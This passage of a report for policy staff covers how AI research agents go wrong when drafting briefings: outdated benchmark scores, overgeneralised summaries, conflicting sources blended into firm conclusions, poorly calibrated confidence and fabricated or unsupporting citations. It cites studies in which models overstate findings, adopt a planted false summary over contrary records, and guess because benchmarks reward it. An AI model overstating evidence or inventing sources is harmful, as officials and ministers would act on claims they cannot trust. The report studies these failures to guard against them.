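Abstracts make the delay hard to see. An estimated 52.5% of them (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. That estimate rests on a language model's labels, which Gringras and Salahshoor corrected using 231 papers they had also coded themselves. A summary may drop a study's limits, but the conclusions in these abstracts already omit which model the study tested. An aide who reads "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning" can't tell that the sentence might describe a free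 chatbot from two years earlier.

The audit does not show that the papers are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the experiments, and a weakness found in a 2023 model may well persist in 2026. They also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further from the frontier than papers with positive ones. They found no clear difference, so an aide cannot dismiss a study as out of date just because it is pessimistic.

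### FrontierMath, fourteen months apart

Some claims, though, go badly out of date. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between strong models.

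Suppose an aide now asks how well AI handles research-level mathematics, and the agent finds the launch paper. The briefing reports that the best systems solve about one in twenty of the hardest problems. The paper is real, less than two years old, and supports that claim. But a minister who reads the briefing would come away believing nearly the opposite of the truth, because the score has since risen by more than 90 points. The two scores come from different versions of the tier, so the difference is not exact, but a revision of the problems is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

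An age limit on sources would not have been a reliable safeguard, because many offices would accept a fourteen-month-old paper as recent, and on most policy subjects they would be right. When a briefing cites a benchmark score, the agent has to search for the latest result on that benchmark, and the briefing should give the date beside the score.

### Three withdrawn manuscripts

Quoting the latest announcement carries a different risk, because its results may soon be withdrawn. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Constantin (2026),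 in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes mathematicians advising the company, who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

The three withdrawn manuscripts were about 0.4% of the 722 released, so a briefing written on the evening of 6 October about the whole release would have needed only a small correction, but one about a withdrawn result would have been wrong in its main claim. If it had cited all three papers as separate support for a conclusion, it would have counted one mistake as three pieces of evidence.

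OpenAI announced the withdrawal in a history file in the manuscripts' repository. An agent working from the first day's news stories would have missed it. For results only days or weeks old, staff can recheck the original page for corrections just before the briefing goes out. This takes a few minutes and does not require them to follow the mathematics.

### What a dated claim needs

A reader can tell how current a capability claim is only if it comes with the model, its exact version, the settings, the tools and the date of the test. Gringras and Salahshoor ask for all of these in VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist they propose for authors.

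The version matters because one product name can cover several models of very different ability. Settings include whether the model was in reasoning mode, which lets it work through a problem at length before answering. Of the papers that tested a model with such a mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on. Tools include web search and code execution, and only 5.6% of full texts on models that could use tools stated whether the model had access to them.

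To show how such choices might combine, Gringras and Salahshoor start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. They apply nine downgrades, including weaker models, no reasoning and no tools, and arrive at 9.9%. This is only an illustration, because six of the nine steps are estimates from the nearest public comparisons, and the three measured steps also switch to an older model.

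"AI can solve 98% of the hardest mathematics problems" is nearly useless because it omits the model, the benchmark and the date. "GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026" is much better, although a careful reader would still want to know how long the model could reason, whether it could run code and how many attempts it had. Similarly, a percentage from an experiment on whether AI speeds up AI research means little without the tool the researchers used and the month they used it. If the paper gives no test date, the briefing should say so beside the figure.

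## What summaries leave out and overstate

A briefing can name the right model, version and test date and still misreport the study. A language model has to drop nearly everything in a long paper to condense it into a few sentences. Most of these details would not affect a decision, but some would.

### Four omissions in one passage

*Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) compared policy briefs that scientists wrote about their own papers with briefs that models wrote from the same papers. One of the papers was about whether countries plan to remove enough carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. According to the scientists' brief, the most ambitious national proposals would remove 0.5 billion tonnes a year more by 2030 than in 2020, and 1.9 billion more by 2050. These proposals tend to fall short of scenarios that meet the Paris Agreement by hundreds of millions of tonnes in 2030 and by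 as much as several billion in 2050.

GPT-4o's account of the findings contains none of these figures. GPT-4o wrote that national proposals do not match the scenarios, that they rely heavily on forests and other land, and that countries have committed little to newer technologies. A minister could not tell from this whether the shortfall was small or large.

GPT-4o also left out the finding that the proposals come close to sufficient in a scenario where the world uses much less energy. It did not mention that the estimate assumes a number of countries maintain their current removals, or that nobody knows how far the proposals will be followed by firm policies. Leaving out the finding probably does the most damage, because the shortfall then seems to hold in every scenario and the minister does not learn that deeper emissions cuts could close the gap.

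In another pair, the scientists wrote that efforts to remove fossil fuel subsidies fail more than 90% of the time, and advised governments to focus on the most damaging fuels, especially coal. Gemma 3 12B's list of policy implications included the failure of current strategies but left out the failure rate and the advice about coal.

Models can also add things that a paper lacks. When summarising a study of inequality and carbon removal, Qwen3-8B suggested public or cooperative ownership of the removal technologies and a switch to progressive income taxes. Wu and colleagues say the paper proposes neither. They also object to Qwen3-8B's advice on capping profits, but the scientists' own brief does discuss profit caps, as a measure that could reduce inequality at the risk of too much or too little carbon removal. Qwen3-8B presented this trade-off as a recommendation, with a vaguer warning.

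Wu and colleagues chose these passages to illustrate problems, so the passages do not show how often those problems occur. Each is only part of a brief, and the models were much less capable than today's.

### How a narrow result becomes a general one

A study's result applies to the people, conditions and period it covered. A summary that drops any of these limits broadens the claim, even if the model invents nothing. One trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two once-weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe option for improving blood sugar control in these patients. A doctor reading that would not know the doses, the length of the trial or that the comparison was with a placebo.

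In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Four models were in wide use when the study began in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. In March 2025 the researchers tested six newer ones: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

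Two coders looked in each text for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- a generic claim, which describes a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- a result in the present tense, which extends a finding about a past sample to the present day;
- a recommendation to act, where the study only described what happened.

The researchers recorded an overgeneralisation when a summary contained a broad conclusion and the original did not. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing who or what had written them, and mostly agreed.

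Asked simply to summarise 100 medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o introduced a broad conclusion in 48 summaries, LLaMA 3.3 in 71, DeepSeek in 29 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14. Summaries from the three Claude models did not differ clearly from the originals in this respect. Peters and Chin-Yee report that newer models tended to do worse, but ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. The number of texts with a broad conclusion rose from the abstracts to the summaries by 30 for GPT-4 Turbo, 45 for ChatGPT-4o and only 21 for ChatGPT-4.5, the newest of the three.

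The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise full medical articles. They compared the results with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that medical experts write for other experts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as the human ones to contain a broad generalisation. The human summaries did not differ clearly from the articles in this respect.

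The "five times as likely" figure is an odds ratio (4.85, with a 95% interval from 3.06 to 7.70), so an aide who wrote that models overgeneralise five times as often as people would be overstating the result. Odds compare the number of texts that have a broad conclusion with the number that do not. Among the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's plain summaries. That is 3.25 times as many, but the odds rose from 20:80 to 65:35, a factor of 7.4. The human writers in the comparison also set a high standard. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press officers, for example, have more reason to exaggerate.

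They counted departures from the original wording without judging whether the evidence might have justified a broader claim, so some of these changes would mislead nobody. In AI research, though, a change of tense can easily matter because results go out of date so quickly.

### Evidence from newer models

Those ten models are now old, so an aide cannot use their error rates to judge how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 overgeneralises. But the tendency persists. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found conclusions stronger or broader than the cited evidence in reports from seven systems, including Opus 5.5 and Gemini Deep Research.

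In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied a given research question. For each paper a model cited, Zyskind compared the model's description of how much of the question the paper covered with an independent check. Across 40 questions from newly accepted papers, the models said 43 times that a cited paper answered all or nearly all of the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong.

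When Zyskind asked the models to check each paper separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. On a larger set of constructed questions they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims, and in a related set they kept 230 of 245 correct ones. This suggests that the overstatement often arises when the models write the answer, since they could read the papers well enough to correct it. These figures cannot be compared with Peters and Chin-Yee's to tell whether models have improved, because Zyskind measured how well a paper answered somebody else's question, while Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with a paper's own conclusions.

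Summaries may overstate findings partly because models rate broad statements as more credible than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, as more credible than both laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generic wording for reporting science, while the human respondents disliked it.

### Close to experts, except on contradictions

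Models do much better under some conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family on 24 papers about whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer. The models filled in a long questionnaire about each paper's methods, results and reliability. Three specialists from a group of seven answered the questions that required expert knowledge.

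Adding GPT-5's answers to the experts' did not change the overall level of agreement, so by this measure GPT-5 behaved like another expert. The two Gemini models were more lenient. One paper only correlated changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, but one model judged that it met eight of the ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, and the other judged that it met all ten.

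The researchers also examined 75 written answers from each model by hand. GPT-5 invented and distorted nothing. It left out something the experts mentioned in 67 answers, and added something from the paper they hadn't mentioned in 62. The first figure overstates the problem, because the standard combined the answers of three people who often picked different points. Most of the omissions were minor. The more serious ones concerned methods. Models often failed to comment on the sample size, the country of the study or possible errors in the paper.

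GPT-5's clearest weakness was missing contradictions within a paper. A human reader had found 13, such as an inconsistency about which mice a study had used. GPT-5 found one of them when it read the full papers, and 12 when it was given only the relevant passages. It also found five real contradictions the human had missed, and reported two that were not real.

The difference may have arisen because GPT-5 had trouble connecting distant passages while answering dozens of questions. Isolating the passages also made the task easier, because the model no longer had to find them. The researchers instead attribute the difference to the models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, but this is doubtful because they had chosen models whose windows could hold a whole paper and the questionnaire. The result means that a model writing a briefing can accurately extract a figure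 from a paper's abstract but miss a table on a later page that contradicts it.

### TasteVal in one sentence

An agent researching how much AI is speeding up AI research might well find *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments. The model under test described each experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI.

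Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent. At least two attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard for that task. If that attempt used 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model used 20 to reach the same score, the model was twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human standard. It refused one task, so its average covers only seven.

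A faithful sentence for a briefing might read:

> In tests published in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for seven small AI research tasks, and a separate AI agent carried them out. Claude was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

An overgeneralised version is much easier to remember:

> AI is now more than twice as good at AI research as the best human experts.

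| Faithful version | Overgeneralised version | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | AI | The result belongs to one model. Fable 5.1 scored 1.68 on the same seven tasks, with an interval that includes equality with the experts. |
| Choosing experiments | AI research | The models did not choose which problems to study or write the code. |
| Efficient with computing time | Good | The figure concerns the computing needed to reach a score, not the quality of the final result. |
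| Best human attempt on each task | Best human experts | The 24 experts were spread across eight tasks, so each standard was the best of a few attempts. |
| Seven small tasks | (nothing) | Each task used one chip and had fast, reliable scoring. |
| 1.15 to 4.37 | (nothing) | The true advantage could be slight or very large. |

The clear scoring may matter a great deal. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance with so few tasks, and the experts had worked with the scoring visible. But researchers at the frontier often lack such a clear measure of progress.

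A summary would also be misleading if it included only the limitations that weaken the result. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to improve the models' performance, and an average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5, compared with $9,123 for a human. Opus 5.5 might have done considerably better with a budget similar to the human's.

A legislator cannot tell how much AI is speeding up AI research, even from the faithful sentence. If waiting for experiments takes up half of a research project's time, making that half 2.3 times as fast would, by Amdahl's law, make the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast. The real gain would depend on how a laboratory divides its time, which TasteVal did not measure.

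### Why readers miss omissions

Omissions are harder for a reader to catch than false statements, which can be checked against the source. An aide who reads that Opus 5.5 beat the experts on 80 tasks can look for that number in the paper and find eight. But if the briefing leaves out the interval from 1.15 to 4.37, the aide has nothing to look up, because the citation works and every sentence in the briefing matches the source.

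The aide would have to read the paper to find the omission, and know enough about the subject to see which missing details matter. Even specialists differ on which ones do. In the microbial cancer study, the experts' written answers overlapped least on the questions about methods and limitations. A second reader therefore helps, but may well miss other details.

### Prompts and templates

In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, compared with a plain request. On the medical abstracts, DeepSeek's overgeneralised summaries rose from 29 to 67 out of 100, and ChatGPT-4o's from 48 to 61. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its count fell from 14 to 8. Asking models to work step by step made no clear difference. Newer models may respond differently to both instructions.

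Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, worked better. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many chat products do not let users change this setting, so staff may need technical help to lower it. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers make their systems report results in the past tense, but they did not test the idea.

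Zyskind measured the effect of a fixed template. The model first judged, yes or no, whether anyone had studied the question, then checked each cited paper separately. Its answer followed the template, stating the judgement and explaining what the closest paper had left unanswered. No one had studied any of the questions, and across six systems working from the same papers, the share of answers that plainly said so rose from 52% to 92%. Asking a model just to begin with its judgement raised the share only to 63%, because the rest of the answer still made earlier work sound more complete than it was.

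The microbial cancer study also used a detailed template but had no comparison group without one, so it cannot show how much the template helped. Headings alone are probably not enough, because GPT-4o left the carbon removal figures out of a section headed "Scientific Research Findings".

A more demanding form for each source could have fields for the main result and its uncertainty, what the researchers tested and when, what they compared it with, any conditions in which the result did not hold, and the limits they stated. The model would fill each field from a passage in the paper, or write "not reported". An omission would appear as an empty field, which a reader can notice without knowing the subject. Zyskind's results make this approach promising, though they come from a much narrower task than writing a policy briefing.

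Once the briefing is drafted, staff can check each sentence about a study by giving a model the sentence and the full paper and asking whether the sentence claims more than the researchers tested. They should start a new conversation for each sentence and have the model quote any limitation in the paper that the draft left out.

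## When uncertain evidence becomes a firm conclusion

A briefing can describe every study accurately and still draw a conclusion that the studies together do not support. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists reconciling sources, rather than looking up scattered facts, among the main challenges for a deep research agent.

### How false confidence arises

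Suppose one experiment finds that AI tools make researchers 40% faster, and another finds that they make researchers 20% slower. A model might write that the tools make researchers about 10% faster, which neither experiment found. The first experiment may have tested newcomers on small projects and the second experts on large ones, and a minister would learn more from that difference than from the average.

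*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls this fault a missed conflict, where an agent blends sources that disagree on a core claim into one unqualified conclusion. Differences only in wording or detail do not count as conflicts. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) distinguishes conflicting research findings from conflicts caused by outdated or false information. An agent can drop an outdated page once it has found the current one, but if two sound studies disagree, it should report both.

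Counting one piece of evidence several times also produces false confidence. Suppose an aide thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, then reads an interview that would be three times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false. The interview should raise the aide's estimate to 75%. A model that finds three news stories about the interview and treats them as independent would multiply the odds by three each time, giving 27 to 1, or 96%.

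This could easily happen with an interview that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave in November 2026 about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The interview is reported in both The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) and Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Only Faisal names the newspaper that interviewed him, the *Financial Times*, so an agent could take the two stories for two interviews.

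The same coverage shows how wording gets firmer. Both articles report that Kavukcuoglu called self-improvement "a major factor" in the laboratory's progress, and Faisal adds that he stopped short of claiming the process runs on its own. But in Faisal's headline, self-improvement "drove" the recent run of models. An agent that reads only the headline would pick up the stronger claim.

### A false summary against a set of records

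Models may also give a weak source as much weight as a strong one, or more. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with 100 constructed research tasks. In one, the agent had to name the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document stated the answer, but the agent could work it out from either the certificate and delivery records or a second set of payment and gate records.

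The researchers then added a short trade-publication review that named the wrong supplier, but kept all the records that refuted it. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four models got right, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Without the false summary | With the false summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
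| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 |

Agents that adopted the false answer tended to search less and see fewer of the records. Some had already retrieved the evidence against it. Prompting agents to verify what they found reduced the damage but did not remove it.

The test was hard for the agents because only the false document stated an answer outright and the search tool returned only extracts. In a different agent framework, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 48 points instead of 66. But research evidence is often structured similarly. A press release may state that a tool doubled productivity, while the results that would qualify the claim are in the tables of a long paper.

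### Reports written from sources that disagree

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, cite an earlier finding that the evidence retrieved for a quarter of open questions is contradictory, even when the question is unambiguous. In their own test, they gave three smaller models conflicting passages on 100 contested topics, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and asked for a three-paragraph report on each topic. They then split the reports into individual claims and checked each claim against every passage.

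Between 50% and 56% of the claims had at least one passage that supported them and at least one that opposed them. Asking the models to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts lowered the share by less than two percentage points. More detailed rules were no better overall and raised the share for Qwen3-32B.

Liu and colleagues call these results suggestive, partly because their measure can penalise good practice. It may count "Laboratory A reports a speed-up, and laboratory B reports none" as two one-sided claims, although the sentence presents the disagreement fairly.

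Pointing out specific conflicts between a model's answer and the evidence worked better than a general instruction to heed the evidence, at least on multiple-choice questions. Four models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, using ten web documents per question. The researchers then told each model where the documents conflicted with its answer and had it answer again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points. The feedback occasionally made a correct answer wrong. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer to say that chewing it is illegal, because several authoritative-looking pages said so.

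Staff can apply the same idea before drafting starts by asking the agent for a list of findings, each with the original study or interview behind it. They can then merge the entries that share an origin and mark the pairs that disagree. The agent writes its conclusion from this list, and a reader can check whether each marked disagreement appears in the text.

### Measuring calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage they use. An office can judge a briefing tool the same way. Staff could ask the tool to put a confidence level on each of 100 claims, then check what share of the claims at each level are true.

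| Stated confidence | Claims | True claims | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of claims, is (50 × 20 + 30 × 10 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 13 points. Statisticians call this the expected calibration error. The tool in this example is overconfident, and its overconfidence is greatest in the claims a minister would rely on most.

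A tool with a small gap is not necessarily useful. In the example, 63 of the 100 claims were true, so a tool that gave every claim a confidence of 63% would have no gap, but it would not help the minister decide which claims to trust.

As with outdated facts, a model's internal signals can be more informative than its prose. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's error rate on multiple-choice questions fell as a measure of its internal confidence rose (a correlation of −0.97 across groups of answers). The measure also predicted when the model would decline to answer. But developers have given models little reason to put that confidence into words.

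### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to how developers train and grade models. In the first stage of training, a model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, the paper's analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

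Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues list gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses.

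Their remedy is to state a required confidence *t* in the question and deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for an error. A correct answer still earns one point and abstaining earns zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a required confidence of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. A guess that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.2 and is worth giving.

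The 2025 paper mistakenly prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would reward guessing at any confidence above 67%. The correct figure appears in the version *Nature* published in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

That version also tests the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often when the prompt set a higher threshold, but not often enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

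The researchers then tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 under ordinary accuracy scoring, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But the safeguard raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 when errors carried a one-point penalty.

Other work supports parts of this account. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a moderate reward during training for saying "I don't know". Wrong answers fell without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human ratings is another cause because it rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

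The argument fits questions with one correct answer, such as a person's birthday, better than it fits the questions a briefing must address. "How much is AI speeding up AI research?" has no single answer to mark right or wrong, and a briefing that said only "I don't know" would be little use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not cover hedged answers. An office can still use the threshold by telling the model how sure it must be before it states something as fact. Telling GPT-5 about the one-point penalty, with no other safeguard, raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18, so the instruction helps but leaves many errors.

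### Standard terms for uncertainty

Human advisers had trouble conveying uncertainty long before language models. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked the analysts who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, now tie words such as "likely" to numerical probabilities. The American intelligence scale comes from a directive that sets standards for analysis.

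| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

American intelligence analysts call an event with a probability of 85% "very likely", but the IPCC calls it only "likely". A model is trained on much text that follows one scale or the other, and far more that follows neither, so a briefing that uses these words has to give the numbers as well.

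Both systems also separate the probability of an event from confidence in the judgement. The IPCC bases confidence on how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees. An adviser can say with very high confidence that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The adviser might also put the chance that AI has doubled the pace of research at 50%, but with low confidence, because one good study could change that estimate a lot. The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

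Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) tested whether models could recover the experts' confidence labels in *ClimateX*, a collection of 8,094 statements from IPCC reports. The models chose the right label at most 47% of the time, and they were consistently overconfident about statements that the experts had rated low or medium confidence. Those models are now very old, and the test covered the experts' confidence in their own statements, not the model's confidence in a synthesis. An office that wants calibrated terms from a current model should check a sample of the model's claims, as in the 100-claim example above.

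### Two statements from Google DeepMind

An aide asking how much AI is speeding up AI research could now quote Google DeepMind on either side. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and the laboratory attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. In the interview published on 29 November, however, Kavukcuoglu called self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

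A model could turn this into a firm conclusion in one direction:

> AI is now driving progress at Google DeepMind, as the laboratory's own chief has confirmed.

Or in the other:

> Google's own data show that AI is not speeding up AI research.

The first omits the October finding and treats "a major factor" as the main cause. The second turns "no significant acceleration" at one laboratory into no acceleration anywhere, and omits the later statement. Neither source supports a compromise such as "AI is moderately speeding up research at DeepMind", although it would sound more careful.

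The two statements may be compatible, because a steady pace is judged against earlier years and AI's contribution against what would have happened without AI. Suppose the laboratory's models usually gain 10 points a year on some index, and harder problems would have cut the gain to 7 points in 2026. If help from AI made up the other 3 points, AI accounted for 30% of the progress even though progress did not accelerate. The pace may also have changed after the October report, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

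Figures on coding do not settle the matter. The News International reports that the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If the laboratory's overall pace was steady during those months, this measure of AI's role in coding more than doubled without visibly affecting progress. Decrypt also gives the 88% figure, but both outlets took it from Google's report, so the second article is not independent confirmation.

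A conclusion that keeps the disagreement might read:

> Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report found that AI had not significantly sped up its research overall, but in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief called AI self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. Both could be true if AI is offsetting a slowdown that would otherwise have happened, or if the pace has risen since the report. We have low confidence in any estimate of the overall effect, and this evidence covers only one laboratory. The laboratory's capability index for each month since September, with the computing power and staff behind each model, would help to settle the question, as would a comparison of similar projects done with and without AI.

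If the index rose faster while computing power and staff grew at their usual rates, that would be evidence of a real acceleration. The comparison of projects would instead measure how much AI contributes, and it could show a large effect even if the index stayed on its old trend.

### When a decision-maker needs a clear answer

A minister who must decide within days may fairly object that they cannot act on "the evidence is mixed". Advisers sometimes hedge to protect themselves, and a briefing that qualifies every sentence does not help anyone choose.

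But a minister can make a clear decision on uncertain evidence. Suppose a rule requiring laboratories to report their pace of research would cost £1 million, and would prevent £10 million of harm if AI is speeding up that research. The rule is then worth having if the probability of a speed-up is above 10%. The minister could support it without knowing which DeepMind statement is the better guide. A stricter rule that cost £6 million for the same benefit would need a probability above 60%, which is hard to justify from the DeepMind evidence alone. A briefing that presented the speed-up as proven would have led the minister to adopt both rules, and one that presented it as disproven would have led them to reject both.

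The adviser can still put a plain answer first: "Do not assume that AI has sped up DeepMind's research overall. The company's last published assessment found no significant speed-up, but its chief's later remarks are a reason to check again before the bill's next reading." If the minister wants a single number, a named official should give a best estimate with a range and explain what would change it. A model can help assemble the evidence, but the official must be able to defend the estimate to the minister.

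## Citations that do not exist or do not support the claim

An official who has to defend an estimate to a minister needs sources that exist and support the briefing's claims. Suppose a briefing states that AI has doubled the speed of research at leading laboratories, and gives four citations. The first is to a paper that does not exist. The second gives a made-up address on a real laboratory's website. The third links to a blog post that its owner has since deleted. The fourth links to *TasteVal*, which is real but measured how efficiently models choose experiments, not how fast laboratories work.

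| Fault | What an aide finds on checking | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented work | No match, or a similar paper by other people | Search a catalogue for the title and authors together |
| Invented address | An error page | Look for an archived copy and find none, though this is weak evidence |
| Page gone offline | An error page | Find an archived copy |
| Unsupported citation | A working page on the right subject | Read the relevant passage |

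Citations to works that do not exist get the most attention, partly because some have appeared in government papers. In tests of AI systems that search the web, however, citations that do not support the claim are much more common.

### How a model makes up a reference

When a model writes a reference from memory, it combines author names, journal names and technical terms that often occur together in a field, according to *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The result looks right because references follow a rigid format. One paper at a leading AI conference in 2025 cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, which Xu and colleagues could not find in any major database.

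Many fabricated citations contain real details. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) found a survey that cited a real paper, Self-Refine, under its correct preprint number but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. An aide who looked up the number would find a real paper and might well check no further. İlter cautions that such errors do not prove a model wrote the reference, since a careless author or faulty reference software could make some of the same mistakes.

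Retrieval should prevent invented web addresses, because the system can copy the address of a page it has opened. But systems that can search do not always do so. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* examined about 14,000 real conversations and found that Gemini fetched no pages for 34% of its responses, and GPT-4o fetched none for 24%. Any address in such a response has to come from the model's memory, and web addresses follow patterns that are easy to imitate.

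Retrieval can also bring in other people's errors. A search index may still list a page that has gone offline, and the agent may copy an invented reference from a genuine paper. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

### References from memory

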